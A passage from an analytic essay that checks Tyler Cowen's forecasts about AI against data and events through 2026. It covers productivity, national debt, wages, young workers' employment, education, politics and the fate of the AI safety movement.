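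Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, by contrast, thinks productivity growth took off in 2025, after years in which companies had paid the costs of reorganizing around AI without yet seeing the benefits. Ma (2026) describes his view in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The official accounts can't directly show whether he is right because they have no line for AI's contribution, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*.

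Spending on data centres also makes it harder to judge AI's effect on productivity from GDP, because it raises GDP whether or not AI makes anybody more productive. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect on GDP without any productivity gains. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about a percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count as American output. The buildout had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

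Those figures are for the level of GDP. The boom began in mid-2024, so 0.6% is somewhat more than a quarter of a percentage point a year, about half of Cowen's forecast. None of that growth comes from AI doing useful work, and it could reverse. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. Growth from investment in AI may be confused with growth from its use for years, since *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that AI investment will average about 3.6% of GDP through 2032.

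### How long half a point could stay hidden

Suppose annual growth varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The uncertainty in an average over n years (its standard error) is then 2/√n. By a common convention, an effect is statistically significant when it is at least twice its standard error, so a half-point effect would take 64 years to reach that threshold (2 × 2/√64 = 0.5).

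In the official annual figures for 2000 to 2024, the standard deviation is about 1.8 points, which shortens the wait to about 52 years. Most of that variation comes from the 2009 recession and the pandemic. If growth varied as little as it did in the 2010s, when the standard deviation was about half a point, four years would be enough. Both calculations understate the difficulty, because nobody knows exactly what growth would have been without AI, and something else might have caused a detected increase.

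Larger effects would show up much sooner. At 4.5% growth, the same test takes about two years, and a single year at 10% would be more than four standard deviations above the old average. A few years of data could therefore show that Cowen's forecast was too low, but could hardly confirm it. It is too early to judge the half-point forecast, but his expectation that growth would not take off in the short run has held up through the third quarter of 2026.

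### The argument from market prices

Cowen also wrote in February 2025 that traders know about AI and that market prices at the time did not imply a very rapid transformation. Interest rates should reflect such expectations, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. In the simplest textbook model, eight extra percentage points of expected growth raise the interest rate after inflation by about eight points, and the half point Cowen forecasts raises it by about half a point. Rates at ordinary levels are therefore decent evidence against an imminent explosion in growth, but they hardly help distinguish Cowen's forecast from no effect at all.

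Borrowing costs have since gone up. Brown reports that inflation reached 3.8% in October 2026 and that the Federal Reserve had more room to raise rates. In Furman's analysis, the spending boom itself also puts upward pressure on rates. Neither explanation requires investors to expect faster growth. Share prices have moved far more. Furman finds that seven companies at the centre of the AI buildout more than tripled in value after ChatGPT's release, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the largest technology firms' investment makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. So investors expect something dramatic from AI companies, but a few companies can make huge profits without much change in national growth.

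By September 2026 Cowen was challenging people who fear an AI catastrophe to name investments that would profit from their view. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that they already had, and that their advice was mostly bullish. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some had recommended options that pay out only if the whole stock market rises steeply. People worried about safety expect AI to become extremely powerful and think there is some chance that it then kills everyone, but only the first belief affects most portfolios.

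Yglesias explains in his reply why people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity don't bet against the market, and the advice to buy Nvidia paid off. He concedes it is "a little embarrassing" that their view is so hard to tell apart from ordinary optimism about AI. But Cowen expects too much of markets here, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A trader could profit only if other investors became frightened first.

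### Land and natural resources

*Average Is Over* also predicted that land and natural resources would gain value because they would stay scarce. American house prices roughly doubled in the ten years after the book, and land usually accounts for most of such a rise. Brent crude oil fell from an average of about $109 a barrel in 2013 to about $82 in 2023. The forecast has partly held up, but low interest rates and restrictions on building explain the rise in house prices better than machine intelligence does. The AI boom has more directly raised some prices, such as those of memory chips, which Carollo and colleagues mention, but manufacturers can make more chips.

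### AI and the national debt

Cowen has linked AI to the US debt since 2023, when he wrote that an extra half a percentage point of growth might make the difference between an easy path and a fiscal crisis. His statements in 2026 differ on whether half a point is enough.

In January, according to TBPN Digest, Cowen said that a full point of extra growth would solve the debt problem, but he expected only half of that. He therefore predicted about six years of roughly 7% inflation over the next ten to fifteen years, which would shrink the real value of the debt. Later that month, TBPN Digest reported that he expected the government to finance itself more with newly created money. In May he told the New York audience that with growth of 2.5% the debt "actually converges to a manageable level", and New Savanna's description of the talk calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

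Cowen thus seems to have become more optimistic about the debt without changing his growth forecast. The January evidence is weaker because it comes from TBPN Digest, whose summaries are machine-written. In its own list of key points, the 7% inflation lasts through the next decade, which is a different forecast from half a dozen years of it spread over ten to fifteen.

The May claim also looks too confident. On a debt of $39 trillion, half a point of extra growth lets the government borrow about $195 billion more each year without raising the debt relative to GDP, compared with a fiscal 2025 deficit of about $1.8 trillion. Faster growth would also bring in more tax, and that gain would build up over time if Congress did not spend it. But CSIS notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official projections, added an allowance for AI productivity gains in February 2026. Adding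 Cowen's half point to those projections therefore counts some of the benefit twice.

It is too early to judge whether growth will stabilize the debt, or whether the inflation forecast that TBPN Digest attributes to Cowen is right. Inflation of 3.8% is well below 7%, but most of the forecast period is still ahead.

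## Forecasts about work, education and politics, checked against surveys and events

### Pay and the shrinking middle

In *Average Is Over*, Cowen expected good pay to go to people whose skills complement machines. He argued that if machines make many things cheaper, the gains go to the owners of whatever stays scarce, which he listed as good land and resources, good ideas, and "quality labor with unique skills". He saw unskilled labour as plentiful because more countries kept joining the world economy. In a passage that the Kirk Center quotes, he wrote that the United States could no longer "afford as many mid-wage jobs as it used to".

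The middle did shrink, but low-paid workers did much better than he expected. US wage inequality started falling in 2015, two years after the book came out. Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, report that by 2024 the fall had undone about 40% of the rise between 1982 and 2014. Using a government survey of about 400,000 workplaces a year, they found that almost all of the narrowing came from higher pay in low-wage occupations. Pay in middle-wage occupations fell relative to pay in low-wage ones, and clerical and production jobs kept shrinking as a share of employment.

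The biggest change came after 2020. Dube reports in *Inflation inequality meets wage compression* that real wages at the 10th percentile rose by about 15% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 6% at the median and 7% at the 90th percentile. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) attribute this to employers competing harder for low-wage workers, many of whom moved to better-paying firms. In *The recent compression of US wage inequality*, Aboobaker and Skott (2025) put more weight on the special circumstances of the pandemic and warn against expecting tight labour markets to reduce inequality in the long run.

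Dube found in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that these gains were still mostly in place in November 2025, but they have stopped growing. Dror Poleg calculated that by June 2026 the typical raise was 3.5% in the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 4.0% in the highest-paid. Cowen's forecast has partly held up. The middle thinned out, but wages at the bottom rose.

The pay data are also relevant to Cowen's idea of a "hyper-meritocracy", in which employers measure each worker's value precisely. Such measurement should widen the pay gaps between people who do the same job in the same workplace. Roh and Wilmers found that these gaps grew in the early 2010s and have been stable since 2015.

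### Does AI help stronger or weaker workers?

Several experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices and low-skilled agents, but hardly helped the most experienced.

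Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar in a randomized experiment with 758 consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). GPT-4 improved the performance of below-average consultants by 43% and that of the others by 17%. But on a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond the model, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it.

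Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference on average, but owners who had been doing well gained roughly 15–20%, while those who had been struggling lost roughly 8–10%.

Cowen expected the winners to be people who were good at working with the machine, even if they weren't experts at the task, like the amateurs who won at freestyle chess. Large gains for novices are compatible with that. But if an assistant can bring a new employee close to the level of a veteran, skill with AI may be less scarce than he assumed, and so less well paid. The Kenyan result fits his forecast better, because business owners had to decide which advice to follow, and he had said that knowing one's limits would matter more.

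### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best recent evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP for the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could take over or speed up.

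Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the adjustment has not shown up in base pay.

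The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly as a helper. This pattern fits Cowen's distinction between workers who compete with the computer and those who complement it. He did not forecast this divide by age, but he called the job troubles of the young "a harbinger of the new world of work to come". Brookings also quotes him warning that a "slacker twenty-two-year-old with a BA in English" would no longer have a clear path to the upper-middle class.

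It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap has widened from 15% to 19% since July 2025, well after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

### The 2026 forecast about jobs

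In May 2026 Cowen said that AI would not bring mass unemployment but would change most jobs. So far, payroll data are consistent with the forecast about unemployment. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The forecast has no date, so it is too early to judge.

Cowen also said the likely losers were Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners who had spent decades earning elite credentials. According to Lichtenberg, he expected the winners to be people who take the initiative and work out how to use AI agents, including immigrants and workers in poor countries.

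This keeps Cowen's 2013 rule that pay goes to people whose skills complement the machine, but changes his view of who those people are. In 2013 he listed strong mathematical and analytic skills among those that would pay. In 2026 he expected the "egghead class" to "take a tumble in status", and charisma and looks to matter more. He has also become more optimistic about everyone else. In the book he expected most Americans' wages to stagnate or fall, but he now thinks life will feel "more normal, maybe happier" for the vast majority.

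The payroll study gives little support to his new list of losers, because it finds the damage among people starting their careers rather than among senior people like the lawyers and partners he described. Those people could still lose status or bonuses, which the study doesn't measure.

### Layoffs, soft skills, marketing and quiet quitting

Cowen's prediction that many corporations could dismiss large numbers of people without losing output has partly held up, because such cuts have proved possible at some technology companies. Elon Musk cut Twitter's staff by about 80% after buying the company in October 2022, and the site kept running. But advertising revenue fell by about half, partly because advertisers worried about content moderation, one of the functions he had cut. Meta's headcount fell by 22% in 2023 while its revenue rose by 16%. Both companies had plenty of room to cut, and neither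 case shows that AI replaced the people who left or that many corporations could make similar cuts.

Soft skills have probably become more valuable, but the economist David Deming traced that trend back to 1980, so expecting it to continue took little foresight. The forecast that marketing would keep gaining "relative importance" is too vague to judge. Gallup estimated in 2022 that at least half of American workers were quiet quitters. But the share it counted as engaged in their jobs was about the same as in 2013, so the behaviour existed before the term did.

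### Online teaching and coaching

Cowen's 2013 forecast that something close to the world's best education would be online and free within five years came true in one sense. By 2018 anyone online could watch whole courses from Harvard, MIT or Stanford for free, though certificates usually cost money. He wisely left open how many people would want them. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3% of those who signed up for Harvard and MIT's online courses in 2017–18 finished. The Week's summary of the book includes a bolder prediction, that online courses would doom all but the most prestigious colleges, which has not come true.

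He also expected teachers to become more like coaches while AI supplied the information. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 60% of American teachers said they had used AI during the school year, most often to prepare lessons and make worksheets, which were already part of their job.

An experiment published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues suggests that the division of labour needs care. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. The version that gave hints largely removed the harm. It is too early to judge the coaching forecast.

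### Cheating

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann and withdrew from the tournament, implying that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Kenneth Regan, whose study of freestyle chess Cowen had drawn on, analysed Niemann's in-person games and found no statistical evidence of cheating. The International Chess Federation reached the same conclusion in 2023 and fined Carlsen for withdrawing without a valid reason.

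In his 2023 list, Cowen mentions chess cheating and writes that Regan's work "will turn out to be significant". He was right, but he made this prediction five months after the most famous cheating scandal in modern chess.

The change in education is much larger. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates in 2025 and found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Many students asked for explanations or summaries, which is not cheating, but 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. The prediction that cheating would become a major issue has held up.

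Cowen thinks universities are worrying about the wrong thing. "Don't blame the cheaters," he said in May 2026, because cheating was a sign that "the whole system is screwed up". He argued that students use AI to avoid tasks that they won't have to do in two or three years anyway. That forecast comes due in 2028 or 2029. He also overlooks a reason for setting the tasks. Writing an essay on the French Revolution may teach a student to think, even if nobody needs the essay, and the Turkish experiment shows that people can get better answers while learning less.

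By December he was harder on the students. In *AI is about to expose you*, Cowen (2026) wrote that many people who have AI do their homework or work assignments are "simply lazy". Here he blames the cheaters, but this doesn't strictly contradict his earlier view, because a bad system can tempt lazy people.

### Do government, universities and health care adapt slowly?

Cowen's growth forecast depends partly on his claim that these sectors will be "very slow to adjust". Individuals in them, however, have not been slow to try AI. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of physicians using some kind of AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. The Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. The British survey suggests that students adopted AI faster than almost anyone else.

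These figures measure adoption, so they can't settle Cowen's claim, which is about whether institutions reorganize. A doctor who dictates notes to an AI still sees patients one at a time, and a university where nearly every student uses a chatbot may keep the same courses, exams and staff. A better test would be whether these sectors deliver more per worker or charge less, but it is too early to run that test.

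### An "oddly peaceful time"

Cowen's most confident political forecast was that inequality would not lead to revolt. *Average is Over (4) Revolt* (2014), a blog post that quotes passages from the book, gives his reasons. An older population would be more conservative. Crime had fallen for decades while inequality rose, and the riots of the 1960s happened during a golden age of income equality. He also argued that "most envy is local", so people resent a colleague's raise more than a billionaire's fortune. He predicted a new underclass but also an "oddly peaceful time", according to *Average is Ever (6) Stark Vision* (2014). The Economist added that he did not fear protectionism, because most jobs that could go abroad had already gone.

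Three years later Donald Trump won the presidency after promising tariffs, which he imposed in 2018 and on a much larger scale in 2025. In 2020 millions of people joined protests over the police killing of George Floyd, some of which became riots, and murders rose by nearly 30% before falling again. In January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying an election. The forecasts of peace and of little protectionism were both wrong, and The Economist's warning about demagogues looks much more accurate. Cowen was right that older voters would be conservative, but in 2016 they preferred Trump, who did not offer a quiet life.

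His argument that inequality does not cause revolts has held up better than his prediction of calm. American politics became more turbulent just as wage inequality began to fall, which is hard to explain if inequality drives unrest. Cowen made a similar point in an October 2017 column excerpted in *Tyler Cowen of Marginal Revolution Fame* (2017). Poland and the Philippines had turned to nationalists or populists during years of strong growth, and he concluded that voters interpret economic data "through a cultural lens".

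Cowen had already changed his mind about the calm. In *The Complacent Class* (2017), he expected Americans to lose their complacency within about twenty years and then wish they had it back (quoted in mbkamdar, *Book notes*).

One of the book's political forecasts has partly held up. Cowen expected cuts in aid to the poor while the elderly kept their benefits. At first the opposite happened, as Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, expanded from 2014. Then in 2025 Congress cut Medicaid's projected federal funding by about $900 billion over ten years and gave people over 65 a new tax deduction.

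### Existential risk and "radical agnosticism"

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cowen (2023) published a post on whether AI might destroy humanity. He forecast that AI would end a long period without radical technological change and disrupt most people's lives. He also thought there were no real options for international cooperation. But he thought no one could foresee the longer-term results, just as no one in Gutenberg's time could foresee what printing would do. He called existential risk "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and considered "radical agnosticism" the right response.

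He argued that "we should take the plunge" because stability was ending anyway, AI could help with other dangers, and waiting might let China take the lead. He also supported work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and had funded some of it.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine". Alexander argued that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, nobody would know what would happen, but that would be no reason to relax. He added that listing a hundred possible outcomes would not make the chance of death 1%, because the outcomes need not be equally likely. He put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

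Alexander's weakest claim is that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. The probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the objection he had made to counting scenarios. But his main criticism is right. Cowen was not consistently agnostic, since the same post predicted that the good would "considerably outweigh the bad", and by November he was optimistic about alignment in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023). If nobody can foresee such things, Cowen had no basis for predicting a good outcome.

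For Our Posterity, a blog on AI risk, objected that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who did predict it were the ones worried about controlling it. This gives their warnings some weight, though forecasting AI's capabilities is a different skill from forecasting its effects on the world.

The claim about existential risk is too vague to judge. Humanity's survival to December 2026 does not favor Cowen over Alexander, because Alexander also thought survival more likely than not. The claim about cooperation has partly held up. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, but it did not require any of them to slow down.

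### Did the AI safety movement die in May 2024?

Cowen wrote in a Bloomberg column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), that "May 2024 will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died." He thought the movement had peaked in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Since then, senators had proposed more support for AI research, and the big companies had all released better models. He expected work on safety to continue. Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024) makes the milder claim that "AI safetyism", as an intellectual movement, had peaked.

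Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #65* that the timing of such a claim had rarely been worse. Cowen had argued, for example, that top scientists were not publishing models in *Science* or *Nature* that predicted the end of the world. On 20 May, *Science* published a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warning that people might irreversibly lose control of AI. Cowen was literally correct, because the paper was a policy article and not a model, but it hardly suggested that top scientists had lost interest. The next day the European Union gave final approval to its AI Act, which includes safety duties for the most capable models.

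California's governor vetoed the safety bill that Cowen had criticized, but in September 2025 he signed a milder one that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that year. Cowen had expected the rush of state bills to lead to coordinated federal regulation, as had typically happened before. Instead, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposal to block state AI laws, and in December Trump ordered his administration to challenge such laws in court.

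Public opinion also moved towards caution. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed AI development. Voters can worry about AI without forming a movement, and many who worry are concerned about jobs. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race, and argues that the safety field may need a broader base to achieve its goals.

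On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Still, a leading AI company was voluntarily slowing down, citing safety, two and a half years after Cowen pronounced the AI safety movement dead.

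Cowen was wrong that the movement had died, but right that the call for a general six-month pause would get nowhere. Companies have kept building more capable models. In the column, Cowen advised people to "forge ahead" and fix problems case by case, as they had done with printing. Whether that was good advice depends on whether people can correct the most serious AI failures afterwards, so the movement's survival doesn't show that it was bad.
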